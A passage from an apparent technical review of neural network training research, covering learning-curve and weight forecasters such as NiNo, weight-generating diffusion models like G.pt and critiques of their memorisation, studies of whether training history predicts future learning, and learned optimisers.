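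Egele and colleagues tested only fully connected networks, on classification and regression tasks. Their result agrees with that of Städeli and colleagues for small convolutional networks, where the leading candidates were almost interchangeable. It is unlikely to hold for populations like the three varied collections, in which the early leaders often finish well behind. A forecaster could therefore help when learning curves cross late and by a wide margin. A laboratory can check its old logs for such crossings before building a forecaster.

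The comparison should also include the compute needed to produce the forecaster's training data. In *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025) used predicted final scores instead of current ones to decide which runs successive halving should keep. They tested several network designs on a click-prediction dataset. The forecasts gave competitive results, but it was better to put more compute into ordinary successive halving, because the forecaster had to learn from some complete curves and those runs took compute too. Lin and colleagues note that reusing curves from earlier work could reduce the compute needed.

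## Predicting a network's future weights from weight histories

The forecasts described so far help people decide which runs to continue, but a forecast of the weights could shorten a run. If a predictor could estimate at step 1,000 what the weights will be at step 2,000, training could skip the steps in between. Städeli and colleagues, whose own predictor estimates accuracy from checkpoints, regard work on weight prediction as the most closely related to theirs.

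Predicting future weights depends on weights moving in regular ways. In *Introspection*, Sinha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) plotted weight histories from several image classifiers and found that most weights hardly changed during training. A small minority changed a great deal, and these mostly kept rising or kept falling.

### The introspection network

Sinha and colleagues trained a small network to forecast one weight at a time. When a run has reached step $t$, the forecaster takes four values from the weight's history and estimates its value at step $2t$:

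$$(w_0,\; w_{0.4t},\; w_{0.7t},\; w_t) \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{w}_{2t}$$

The forecaster has 40 hidden units between its four inputs and single output. Suppose a weight has the values 0.10, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.20 at steps 0, 400, 700 and 1,000. A straight line through these points gives 0.30 at step 2,000. Weights tend to change more slowly as training goes on, so 0.30 is probably too high, and the forecaster can learn from its examples how much to reduce it.

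Those examples were about 0.8 million weight histories from one run of a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The researchers then used the same forecaster while training other networks. At a few chosen steps, they replaced every weight with its forecast and continued ordinary training from there. They called the forecaster an introspection network because it makes its forecasts from how weights change during training. But the weights belong to a different network, so this is not self-reference in the strict sense.

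| Network and dataset | Accuracy to reach | Steps without jumps | Steps with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.11% | 6,000 | 3,500 |
| Recurrent network, MNIST | 98.65% | 6,500 | 4,200 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 40,000 | about 28,000 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 72% | 196,000 | 179,000 |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and an answer in that row counts as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. The saving shrinks from 42% of the steps in the first row to 9% in the last. The forecaster was trained only on MNIST, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that a stronger network with more varied training histories might do better. They also found that very early jumps tended to harm AlexNet's final result. In another ImageNet classifier, early jumps raised accuracy at first, but it then levelled off.

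On another MNIST network, training with jumps reached 98.22% after 20,000 steps, compared with 97.22% without them. When both had the same 251 seconds, training without jumps reached 97.92%, which cut the advantage from 1 percentage point to 0.3. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the paper treats the forecasting time as negligible.

### The drop after each jump

Accuracy often fell immediately after a jump and recovered within a few steps of ordinary training. Sinha and colleagues attribute the drop to forecasting each weight in isolation. A network's output depends on how its weights combine. Suppose a signal passes through a weight of 2 and then a weight of 0.5, and leaves at its original strength. If both forecasts are 10% too high, the signal comes out 21% too strong, since $2.2 \times 0.55 = 1.21$. If the first is 10% too high and the second 10% too low, the errors nearly cancel, since $2.2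 \times 0.45 = 0.99$. A forecaster that reads one weight at a time has no way to make its errors cancel.

The paper also compares the introspection network with curves fitted to each weight's history in the current run, which require no earlier run. Straight lines brought no significant improvement on MNIST. Quadratic curves reached a best accuracy of 99.19%, close to the introspection network's 99.21%, but only after a search for the right jump length, and some of their jumps damaged the network so badly that it never recovered. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training peaked at 85.29% after 26,500 steps. The introspection network reached that level after 21,200 steps and the quadratic curves after 27,000. In this test, at least, the earlier MNIST run provided useful information that was missing from the curves fitted to the new run.

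On one of the MNIST networks, using a better optimiser helped more than adding jumps. Adam alone reached 99.30%, while plain gradient descent with jumps reached 99.21%. Adding jumps to Adam reduced the steps it needed to reach its usual best from 10,000 to 7,200.

### Weight Nowcaster Networks

In 2023, Jang and colleagues used the Weight Nowcaster Network (WNN) to make these jumps regularly rather than occasionally. "Nowcasting" means forecasting the near future. *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* (Knyazev, Moudgil and colleagues, 2024) describes how WNN works. Adam trains the network for five epochs, WNN forecasts the weights five epochs ahead, Adam continues from the forecast, and the cycle repeats. With perfect forecasts, this schedule would halve the training needed.

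WNN still treats every weight separately. Its main technical change is to divide each weight's history by the range of values that weight has taken over the last five epochs. This puts large and small weights on the same scale, so a rule learned from one network fits another more easily. *Learning from Oblivion* (2025) mentions also applying the method to machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of certain data from a trained network by reversing its training.

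### Permutation symmetry and neural graphs

A forecaster has to read several weights together to avoid mismatched errors, but this is complicated by the symmetry described earlier, in which the hidden units of a layer can change places without affecting the network's function. For example, suppose two networks do the same job, but hidden unit 1 responds to vertical edges and unit 2 to horizontal edges in the first network, while the roles are reversed in the second. Their weights look quite different when written out as lists of numbers. A forecaster that reads such lists has to learn the same pattern separately for every ordering, and a position in the list has no fixed meaning across networks of different shapes.

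The introspection network and WNN avoid this difficulty by following each weight separately. Knyazev and colleagues deal with it in NiNo, short for "neuron interaction and nowcasting". NiNo represents a network as a graph in which every unit is a node and every weight is an edge between two nodes. Each edge carries the last five recorded values of its weight. A graph neural network, a type of network that takes graphs as input, then passes information along the edges. In each layer, node $i$ receives a message $m_{ij}$ from every neighbour $j$ in the set $N(i)$ and averages them:

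$$v_i = \phi_a\Big(\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} m_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $\phi_a$ is a small learned network and $v_i$ is the node's new description. Because an average does not depend on the order of its terms, swapping two hidden units swaps their descriptions and the forecasts for their weights, but changes nothing else. Each edge then updates its description from the two nodes it connects. After three such layers, the forecast for a weight depends on the weights around it.

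A transformer's attention layers, which relate the parts of a text to one another, use several "heads" in parallel. Swapping units within a head leaves the output unchanged, but swapping units between heads can change it. Earlier graph representations did not capture this difference. NiNo adds a node for each head, so that swapping units between heads produces a different graph.

A jump with NiNo takes these steps:

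1. Adam trains the network for 1,000 steps, and the program saves the weights every 200 steps.
2. NiNo turns the five saved copies into one graph and forecasts the change in every weight for a series of future moments.
3. The program picks one of those moments, adds the forecast changes to the weights and hands the network back to Adam.

NiNo predicts weights far ahead at the start of a run and less far ahead as the run continues, because weights change less in later stages. With AlexNet, by contrast, early jumps did harm. NiNo was trained on far more data than the introspection network, with about 1.6 million saved copies of the weights from 1,000 training runs on four small tasks. Its loss is the difference between the predicted and actual changes in the weights.

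### How many steps NiNo saves

Knyazev and colleagues tested NiNo on nine tasks, four of which had supplied its training runs. Five of the tasks were image classification with networks of 14,000 to 63,000 weights, and the other four used small transformers with 1.2 to 3.4 million weights to predict text. For each task, they measured how many steps Adam needed to reach a set validation score and how much each method reduced that number. NiNo had not trained on runs from the CIFAR-100 or WikiText tasks in the table.

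| Method | CIFAR-100 images | WikiText | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through each weight's last five values | 20.7% | 33.3% | 27.3% |
| WNN | 25.0% | 25.9% | 26.5% |
| WNN with NiNo's scaling and jump schedule | 37.8% | 37.0% | 39.8% |
| NiNo with the older graph | 37.8% | 33.3% | 37.1% |
| NiNo | 44.3% | 48.1% | 48.9% |

The first two rows suggest that learning from past runs doesn't always help. WNN had a thousand earlier runs to learn from, but on average it saved no more steps than a straight-line extrapolation that used only the current run. Knyazev and colleagues infer that WNN may have learned a very simple rule. The more elaborate methods in the lower rows saved more steps, but part of their advantage comes from the hand-designed jump schedule. Without the shrinking horizon, NiNo's average saving fell from 48.9% to 40.8%. The straight line always jumped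 the same distance ahead, so the table doesn't show how well it would do with a better schedule.

The clearest benefit of reading weights together came from the graph. On one of the text tasks, NiNo saved 12.8% of the steps with the older graph and 48.9% with the corrected one. NiNo also kept improving with more training runs, while WNN soon stopped. A learned optimiser, which uses gradients and acts at every step, did best on the task it had trained on but poorly on a new one.

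### Forecasting the end of a run

Two studies from 2025 tried to predict much further ahead. *Less is More* (Shou, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) calls this "farcasting". Its forecaster, LFD-2, uses a single linear layer to predict a series of later weights from only the starting and latest weights. In a test on an MNIST classifier with 1.2 million weights, LFD-2 learned from five runs, then used the first 11 saved steps of a new run to forecast the next 90. Its mean squared error at the last step was 1.60 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.68 × 10⁻⁴ for a version that used only the latest weights, so the starting weights added little. They helped far more in artificial linear regression problems, because two points show the direction in which the weights are moving.

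The same study included DistilBERT, a compact language model with 67 million weights, but the evidence is limited. The forecaster trained on the first 30 updates of a single run and predicted the weights for the last 30. The study reports the error in the predicted weights, but not how well DistilBERT would classify text with them.

That omission matters because small errors in the weights can ruin a network. Shou, Ding and Gao (2025), in *Gradient Flow Matching for Learning Update Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, measured both quantities. Their method, GFM, learns a direction of movement for any set of weights at any moment in training. To make a forecast, it starts from the last observed weights and follows these directions to the end of the run. On CIFAR-10, the forecasters predicted the last of 200 recorded states from the first five. For each type of network, they were trained on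 60 runs and tested on 40 new ones.

| Forecaster | Convolutional networks: weight error | Convolutional networks: loss | Transformers: weight error | Transformers: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNN | 0.365 | 3.61 | could not run | could not run |
| Introspection network | 0.421 | 2.37 | 0.054 | 2.23 |
| GFM | 0.485 | 3.37 | 0.043 | 1.12 |

A classifier that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. By this measure, none of the forecast convolutional networks was better than guessing, and those forecast by WNN had one of the highest losses despite having the smallest weight error. GFM's forecasts for transformers had a loss well below 2.30. The main results omit the loss of the last observed checkpoint, so they do not show that using the forecast weights was better than keeping the checkpoint's weights.

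NiNo avoids much of this danger by predicting weights less far ahead and then training with Adam, which corrects errors in the prediction. A forecast of the final weights has to work without that correction, unless training resumes from it.

### Asking for weights with a given loss

A forecaster predicts how a particular network's weights will change from their history, while a generative model of weights learns what trained networks look like in general and produces new ones. Peebles, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022) built such a generative model, G.pt, in *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints*. They started from the observation that an ordinary optimiser trains the same network no faster the hundredth time than the first.

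G.pt takes a network's current weights $\theta$, its current loss $\ell$ and a desired loss $\ell^*$, and outputs new weights $\theta^*$ that should have the desired loss. It is a diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators, which learns to remove noise step by step. For each training example, the researchers picked an earlier and a later checkpoint from the same run and added noise to the later one. G.pt then had to recover the later weights from the noisy version, with the earlier weights and both losses as clues:

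$$\mathcal{L}(G) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\theta^* - G(\theta^*_j,\, \theta,\, \ell^*,\, \ell,\, j)\big\|^2$$

The index $j$ gives the amount of noise in $\theta^*_j$. To use the trained model, one gives G.pt the starting weights, a low desired loss, and pure noise in place of the later weights. G.pt then removes the noise. Instead of a loss, one can specify a classification error or a reward, neither of which gradient descent can optimise directly.

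The dataset contained 23 million checkpoints from more than 100,000 training runs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Starting from random weights it had not seen, G.pt achieved in one update what took gradient descent and Adam thousands. With enough steps and tuned settings, both optimisers overtook it. Feeding G.pt's output back in for another update usually brought only small gains, and it had little ability to reach losses lower than any in its training data.

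G.pt normally learned from 200 checkpoints per training run. When it learned from only the first and last checkpoint of each run, the average test loss of the networks it produced in one step rose from 0.20 to 0.32. The intermediate checkpoints were therefore useful, either because they show the path the weights took during training or because they supply many more examples.

The networks had fewer than 8,000 weights, but the versions of G.pt that trained them had between 347 and 639 million. Each version worked for only one dataset, one network design and one measure of success. The MNIST version needed about 10,000 finished runs of the same network it was supposed to train, each of which had already produced a trained network.

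### Generalisation or memorisation

A generator trained on many finished networks might return a copy of one of them. In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested four weight generators for such copying, including the MNIST version of G.pt. They measured the distance from each generated network to the nearest training network, and compared it with the distance from each training network to the nearest other training network. For G.pt, they also checked every reordering of the hidden units, so that they would still detect a copy whose units had been shuffled.

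| Generator | What it produces | Distance between neighbouring training networks | Distance from generated to nearest training network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | image classifiers | 50.0 | 8.1 |
| HyperDiffusion | networks that encode 3D shapes of airplanes | 109.5 | 7.0 |
| G.pt | MNIST classifiers | 3.64 | 2.25 |

The outputs of the first two generators were much closer to the training set than a newly trained network would have been. The generated networks also behaved like their neighbours in the training set, with nearly the same decision boundaries or 3D shapes. Zeng and colleagues then tried a very simple alternative, adding random noise to networks from the training set. At the same degree of novelty, these noisy copies often performed as well as or better than the generated networks.

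The fourth generator, P-diff, did beat random noise. It was trained on 300 checkpoints saved at consecutive steps of a single run and produced only the last two normalisation layers of an image classifier. Its outputs clustered around the mean of those checkpoints. Averaging 16 randomly chosen checkpoints gave networks with about the same accuracy and novelty, so P-diff had apparently learned to do the equivalent of weight averaging.

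Standard remedies from image generation (shorter training, smaller generators and regularisation) either left the outputs close to the training networks or made the outputs worse. Adding reordered copies of the networks to HyperDiffusion's training data also failed, because with one extra ordering it no longer produced meaningful shapes. An image generator trained on 2,749 flower pictures, as many examples as HyperDiffusion had, did produce new pictures.

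The case against G.pt is weaker than the case against the others. Its distances differ less, and its outputs agree with their nearest training network on 98.2% of test images, while neighbouring training networks agree with each other on 97.9%. Peebles and colleagues had earlier given G.pt the starting weights of runs it had not seen, and checked whether its output was closer to a checkpoint from the same run than to any training checkpoint. It always was for CIFAR-10 and Cartpole. For MNIST, it was closer in only about 15 to 20% of cases when they asked for the lowest losses, which is the setting that Zeng and colleagues examined. The two studies' results therefore agree for that setting, and the later critique does not cover the CIFAR-10 and Cartpole versions. However, the earlier test may have been too easy, because most weights move little during training, so an output that stays near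 its starting weights will also be near the other checkpoints of that run.

Supporters of weight generation have partly accepted the criticism. A second 2026 paper with the short title *Position*, which argues for treating weights as a medium for generative AI, concedes that most results match well-tuned optimisers but do not consistently beat them. It responds that a generator trained on many runs can learn correlations between models that no single run reveals, and that novelty should be judged by structure rather than scores. It leaves open whether this will ever lead to better networks.

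Zeng and colleagues had suggested building the symmetries of weights into the generator, and *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) does this. Many earlier generators needed networks whose units were already in matching order, either because a separate procedure had aligned them or because they came from related runs. Requiring related runs rules out most public collections of independently trained models. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) generates the weights of language models for a requested mixture of training data, and it includes a direct test for copying. Its baseline retrieves the stored model whose data mixture is closest to the request, and a generator that only memorises cannot beat it. The test is important because each generator in the paper learns from at most 85 mixtures.

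### Larger models and the full cost

The evidence for weight forecasting is weaker for larger networks. NiNo saved about 40% of the steps on a text model with 7 million weights and about 15% on one with 29 million. It reached Adam's final score in roughly 30% fewer steps on a model with 111 million weights, built like Meta's Llama 3. That result is notable because NiNo was not trained on that design, but the learning rate explains much of the apparent saving.

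The test measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At the learning rate the researchers used for all their text models, Adam needed 14,000 steps to reach a perplexity of 24.4. At three times that rate, Adam without NiNo reached 24.5 in 10,000 steps. This higher rate was the best of five for Adam alone, and NiNo saved 14% of the steps there. When each method used its own best rate, NiNo still did better, with a perplexity of 22.4 after 14,000 steps, compared with 23.3 without it.

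On ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, a transformer with 11 million weights reached 50.4% accuracy with NiNo and 49.6% without it. The researchers had to shrink NiNo's predicted weight changes to a tenth of their size to keep training stable. All of these tests used models far smaller than current large language models, which have billions of weights or more. Han and colleagues list scaling to large models among the open questions of weight space learning.

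Memory is one obstacle. For the 111-million-weight model, a single NiNo forecast needed 77 gigabytes, slightly more than a training step with the same model. It fitted on the graphics processor only because NiNo used a random 5% of the edges when passing messages.

Knyazev and colleagues count the time that forecasts take. Since NiNo runs once in 1,000 steps, it adds less than 0.5% to the training time of the smaller text models and about 1.5% to that of the largest. These percentages exclude the work of making NiNo, which the paper reports separately. That work took the 1,000 training runs and then up to seven hours on one graphics processor. A full run of the 7-million-weight text model takes about 42 minutes at the measured speed, so a 40% reduction saves about 17 minutes. Ignoring differences in hardware, it would take about 25 such runs to recover the seven hours, and more to recover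 the time spent on the 1,000 runs. Later users don't have to repeat this work because the trained NiNo is public.

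## A test of whether history says more than the current state

Weight forecasters use a network's past, but their tests rarely include a strong baseline that uses only the current state. The past is still likely to matter, because networks with different pasts often learn differently.

### How the past affects later learning

A network that trains on one task after another can gradually get worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of two-class problems of similar difficulty, such as telling cats from houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear model, or worse.

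Starting from an earlier model's weights, known as a warm start, can also make a network less accurate on new data. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on half of their CIFAR-10 training images and then on all of them. They compared it with a network trained on all the images from random weights. The two had similar training accuracy, but with the Adam optimizer the warm-started network classified 74.4% of new images correctly and the fresh one 78.0%.

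The timing of the data matters too. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) blurred the training images at the start of a run and then trained on sharp images for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as without blur.

Some of this damage comes from the learning rate, which is part of the run's current state. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated both experiments with a learning rate that shrank by 3% per epoch, so it was already low when the better data arrived. Resetting the rate to its initial value removed the warm-start gap and greatly reduced the damage from blur. But the learning rate can't explain all of the damage, because Achille and colleagues also found critical periods at a constant rate. Ash and Adams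 could close the warm-start gap with other settings, but the network then largely forgot its earlier training and took about as long to train as a new one.

### Path dependence and the predictive value of the path

These experiments demonstrate path dependence, meaning that different pasts lead to different futures. They do not show that a forecaster needs to know the past, because the blurred images did their harm by changing the weights, which a researcher can still measure.

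Let $H$ be a run's history, $S$ everything the training program currently stores, $M$ some measurement of $S$, and $Y$ the later learning. In the notation used earlier for information, all of the following can hold at once:

$$I(Y;H) > 0, \qquad I(Y;H \mid S) = 0, \qquad I(Y;H \mid M) > 0$$

The past affects the future, but knowing it adds nothing to a complete description of the present, as in the one-weight example. History can add information only when that description is incomplete. In *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) apply the same distinction to a single update. On their account, training has memory only for an observer who lacks part of what the program stores, such as the optimiser's averages or the data order.

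A network's outputs only partly measure its state. In *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (2026), the same two researchers trained copies of a network on the same images with different distortions, then gave both copies the same further training. If the outputs contained everything relevant, this shared training could not have increased the difference between the copies' outputs. It clearly did in 35 of 50 setups. Clearing the optimiser's averages before the shared training reduced this to 22 setups, so the averages accounted for part of the effect. The remaining cases probably reflect differences in the weights that the outputs did not reveal.

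### A probe of future learning

In *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) compared a network's training history with a much fuller measurement of its current state. Their networks had 32 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 units each. Each task was to predict a number that depended on one direction in the input space, so the angle between two tasks' directions determined how similar the tasks were.

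Each history consisted of 12 tasks of 100 updates each, followed by 400 updates on an "anchor" task that all the networks shared. The three regimes had 12 histories each. In the repetitive regime, the same three tasks repeated in turn. In the diverse regime, every task was new. In the conflicting regime, the tasks alternated between near-copies of the anchor task and near-opposites of it. Six more repetitive histories served only as a control, for a total of 42.

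At four points during the anchor task, the researchers copied the network and trained the copy for 100 updates on a new task. The result of this probe is the average reduction in the loss $L$:

$$Y = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100}(L_0 - L_k)$$

A copy whose loss falls early gets a higher value than one that reaches the same loss only at the end.

The current-state baseline predicted $Y$ from 748 features, including weight norms, gradient norms, momentum, the effect of one trial update and the network's outputs for 64 fixed inputs. It also used the loss on the new task before any training. The history model used measurements of the checkpoint and a summary of the run record. The record contained the task and the starting and ending loss for each block of 100 updates, and a simple recurrent model compressed it into at most four numbers. Hofmann and Mäder decided in advance that history had to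 reduce the error by at least 10%, with the lower end of the 90% interval above zero.

### Checking the probe with a positive control

If adding history brings no gain, the probe may be too crude to distinguish one network from another. A positive control tests for this by making a change that certainly affects learning and checking whether the probe detects it.

Hofmann and Mäder rescaled a quarter of the units in each hidden layer. They multiplied a unit's incoming weights and bias by a factor and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. The units pass on positive signals and block negative ones, so the two changes cancel and the network computes the same function.

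The rescaled network learns differently, however. Suppose a positive signal passes through weights $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, and rescaling changes them to 0.5 and 2. Their product is still 1, but a small gradient step changes it at a rate proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 before rescaling and 4.25 after. The product therefore starts to change about twice as fast in the rescaled network.

The probe failed this check at first. The effect was 0.205, but the plan required 0.25, and repeated measurements for one type of new task did not agree closely enough. Under the rules set in advance, the study could neither support nor reject its hypothesis.

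In a second stage, the researchers used stronger rescaling on 12 histories and averaged the responses over 85 updates. The effect now grew with the strength of the rescaling, from 0.208 to 0.684 to 1.447. Averaging three repeats of the unreliable measurement raised its reliability from 0.781 to 0.940, where 1 means perfect agreement. By then the researchers already knew the prediction results, but they did not change the models or their predictions.

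In six additional histories, the researchers reset the 25 least active units of each hidden layer every 400 updates to test whether the probe could detect an actual change in the network's function. The probe detected the change very clearly right after a reset, but not 100 or 200 updates later. Either the networks had recovered by then or the probe was too weak to detect what remained. There was also a small effect after 300 updates, which has no explanation.

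### The result for the next 100 updates

On the six test histories, the baseline had an error of 1.328 and the history model 1.612, so the gain was

$$1 - \frac{1.612}{1.328} = -21.4\%$$

The 90% interval runs from -91.9% to 8.1%, below the required 10%. When the researchers left a whole regime out of the fitting data, the average gain was -80.3%, and only the repetitive regime showed an improvement.

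Overfitting probably explains much of the loss. A larger recurrent network predicted the 24 fitting histories better than the baseline, with an error of 0.289 against 0.326, but it was worse on the validation and test histories. Hofmann and Mäder therefore tried a simpler, fixed summary of the history to reduce overfitting. Its gain was -0.9%, with an interval from -2.4% to 1.3%. This suggests that history added nothing rather than doing real harm. However, the simpler model shared so much with the baseline that a similar result was likely anyway.

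The evidence is thin because there were only six test histories, and reliably detecting a true gain of 10% would take between 195 and 276. All the histories in a regime had the same task sequence, so the records described only three different sequences. The probes came at least 100 updates after the last of the varied tasks, when some traces of those tasks may have faded.

The baseline was also inaccurate. Errors are measured in standard deviations of the responses on the fitting histories, where always guessing the average would give an error of 1. The two predictors had errors of 1.328 and 1.612, so both were poor, though the new tasks in the test may have been harder to predict. The comparison is therefore weak support for the idea that a well-measured state already contains what history could add.

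### Forecasting the final error

In a second study, Hofmann and Mäder tested predictions of a more distant target, the error at the end of a run. They trained 120 small networks on each of 13 families of mathematical functions, for a total of 1,560 runs of up to 240 epochs each. The fitted forecasters learned from 1,000 runs on 12 families, then predicted the final errors for the remaining family.

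| Forecast based on | Error after 12 epochs | After 24 | After 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current validation error, repeated | 0.680 | 0.496 | 0.319 |
| Latest measurements only (snapshot model) | 0.545 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| Compact summary of the run's history | 0.474 | 0.392 | 0.316 |
| Transformer reading the history | 0.481 | 0.401 | 0.321 |

After 12 epochs, the compact history model's error was 30.3% lower than that of predictions from the current validation error. The advantage fell to 20.9% after 24 epochs and 0.8% after 48. The interval at 48 epochs was -19.8% to 15.2%, so the two were indistinguishable.

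The 30.3% reduction in error overstates how useful history was, because the baseline repeats the current validation error and so ignores any further improvement. The snapshot model also had no history of the current run, but it had learned from other runs how such measurements usually develop, and it achieved about two thirds of the reduction. The history model's advantage over the snapshot model after 12 epochs was 13.1%, with an interval from 2.4% to 23.7%.

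Even that advantage disappeared when the forecasters trained on runs from all 13 families. A run's own history therefore seems to have helped mainly with unfamiliar kinds of task.

After 48 epochs, the snapshot model did worse than repeating the current error. The Transformer beat the snapshot model by 15.1%, which met one of the two criteria set in advance, but much of that gain reflects the snapshot model's poor performance. The other criterion required an improvement in at least nine of the 13 families, and the Transformer improved in eight.

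Hofmann and Mäder suggest that history is useful only while the current state is not yet informative about the target. They formed this interpretation after seeing the results. Their two studies also differ in tasks, networks and forecasting models, so a proper test would have to vary the distance to the target within one system.

### Equal loss and different futures

*Training, learning and inference* (Wang, August 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Wang recorded thirteen training histories of nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, and matched checkpoints from different runs by loss, accuracy, number of steps and other simple measures. Some matched checkpoints developed differently as training continued, and an ability that had already appeared could persist, decline or later recover. These cases show that loss or accuracy isn't always enough to predict how training will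 continue, but they don't show how often such predictions fail.

Wang then compared seven groups of information for predicting how a model's answers respond to an update. The useful ones were how close an answer was to changing, how the update acted on that answer, and the current weights together with Adam's averages. Adding the history to these gave "no stable independent gain".

A formula based on this finding predicts the margin $g$ by which the correct answer beats a competitor after an update $\Delta\theta$:

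$$\hat{g} = g + Dg[\Delta\theta] + \tfrac{1}{2}D^2g[\Delta\theta,\Delta\theta]$$

The last two terms are the first- and second-order effects of the update at the current weights. On runs not used in development, the formula correctly predicted whether an answer would be right after the update in 4,652 of 5,088 cases, or 91.4%. Past training enters the formula only through what Adam's averages contributed to the update. The formula predicts only one update ahead, so its success doesn't rule out a role for history in longer forecasts.

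The two studies are compatible because loss gives much less information about a network than the 748 features or the full weights. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) analysed a simple linear network in which they could list exactly what the loss leaves out. Ten numbers determine how this network learns under idealised gradient descent. Four of them determine its outputs and loss. The other six affect neither, but they influence how the first four change, much as $a^2 + b^2$ did in the rescaling example.

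Ger and Barak built two networks that agreed on the first four numbers and differed in the other six. Their outputs were identical, but when training continued, one network's loss stayed on a plateau for a while and the other's did not. The networks' histories might help a forecaster who knew only the loss, but they could not help one who knew all ten numbers, because networks that agree on all ten learn identically.

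The quantities that don't affect the loss can also retain information about earlier training. Ger and Barak trained ten pairs of identical nonlinear networks, giving the networks in each pair different first tasks and then the same final task. With a little noise added, a classifier could still infer the first task from the quantities that don't affect the loss, but it did no better than chance using those that do.

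More elaborate measurements can fail as well. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) tested how often various measures identified which of two checkpoints would improve more over the next 100 steps. On a regression problem, established measures such as the variety of a network's internal features were right 68 to 78% of the time, while a measure of the strength and consistency of the gradient on the new task was right 97.7% of the time. The gradient measure's lead was much smaller on an image task, where it was right 89.9% of the time, against 87.3% for the best alternative.

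In larger models too, pretraining loss doesn't fully predict performance after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares nine versions of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The versions were pretrained with different learning rates and different strengths of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. After fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets, the version that had performed best in pretraining was not always the best. At each learning rate, stronger weight decay led to better results after fine-tuning. Someone choosing a model by its pretraining loss could therefore benefit from checking the weight decay in the run record, although a short fine-tuning test of each checkpoint might reveal the same difference.

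## Update rules learned from many training runs

NiNo and the other weight forecasters occasionally predict a jump in the weights and leave the steps in between to Adam, a formula whose form and constants people chose by hand. A learned optimiser replaces that formula with a small neural network, which meta-training adjusts over many inner runs. Only the network's parameters carry over to a new run, which doesn't need the earlier runs' curves or checkpoints.

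### One step of a learned optimiser

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, explain a design that several recent learned optimisers build on. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient for every weight.
2. The optimiser updates its running averages. Each weight has three averages of its past gradients, with $\beta$ set to 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, so they reach back roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. It also has an average of squared gradients, and each weight matrix has further averages for its rows and columns.
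3. For each weight, the optimiser collects these averages, the current gradient, the weight's value and some measures of how long training has lasted. This makes 39 numbers.
4. A small network with two hidden layers of four units turns the 39 numbers into a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$.
5. The weight changes by a small amount:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - 0.001\, d\, e^{0.001\, m}$$

The same small network, with 197 parameters, updates every weight, so it can train models of any size. The rule combines a very short summary of earlier runs (the 197 parameters, $\phi$ in the earlier notation) with a short summary of the present one (the running averages, $h_t$).

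Such a network can approximate Adam by making $d$ follow the average gradient divided by the square root of the average squared gradient. It can also compare gradient averages over different timescales, which Adam can't do because it keeps only one average of the gradients. If a weight's 10-step average is positive and its 1,000-step average is negative, the gradient has recently changed sign, and a learned rule can take a smaller step. Some learned optimisers also take the training loss as an input, so they can react when a run starts to diverge.

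### Why meta-training is difficult

To improve $\phi$, the outer loop needs to know how a small change in it would affect the loss of an inner run. Each set of weights depends on the one before, so the effect of an early change passes through every later step. Backpropagation through the whole run has to multiply all these dependencies together:

$$\frac{\partial \theta_T}{\partial \theta_0} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial \theta_{t-1}}$$

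For a single weight, as in the earlier worked example, each factor is one minus the step size times the curvature. If every factor is 0.9, a disturbance shrinks to about 0.00003 of its size after 100 steps. If every factor is 1.1, which happens where the loss surface curves downwards, it grows almost 14,000-fold in the same 100 steps. The outer gradient can therefore vanish or explode, especially since inner runs often last thousands of steps.

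A common remedy is to cut the run into short pieces and backpropagate through one piece at a time. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that this biases the result. A rule judged only on the next 50 steps gets no credit for a choice whose benefit appears after 500.

Evolution strategies avoid the long product by testing changed versions of the rule. Suppose an inner run ends with a loss of 1.96 when one parameter of the rule is 0.51, and with a loss of 2.00 when it is 0.49. The estimated slope is $-0.04/0.02 = -2$, so the outer loop raises the parameter. The full method changes all the parameters at random and averages over many such pairs. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to use it, which is that a run is extremely sensitive to the exact value of $\phi$, and averaging over nearby values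 smooths this out. The drawback is that every pair takes two complete inner runs.

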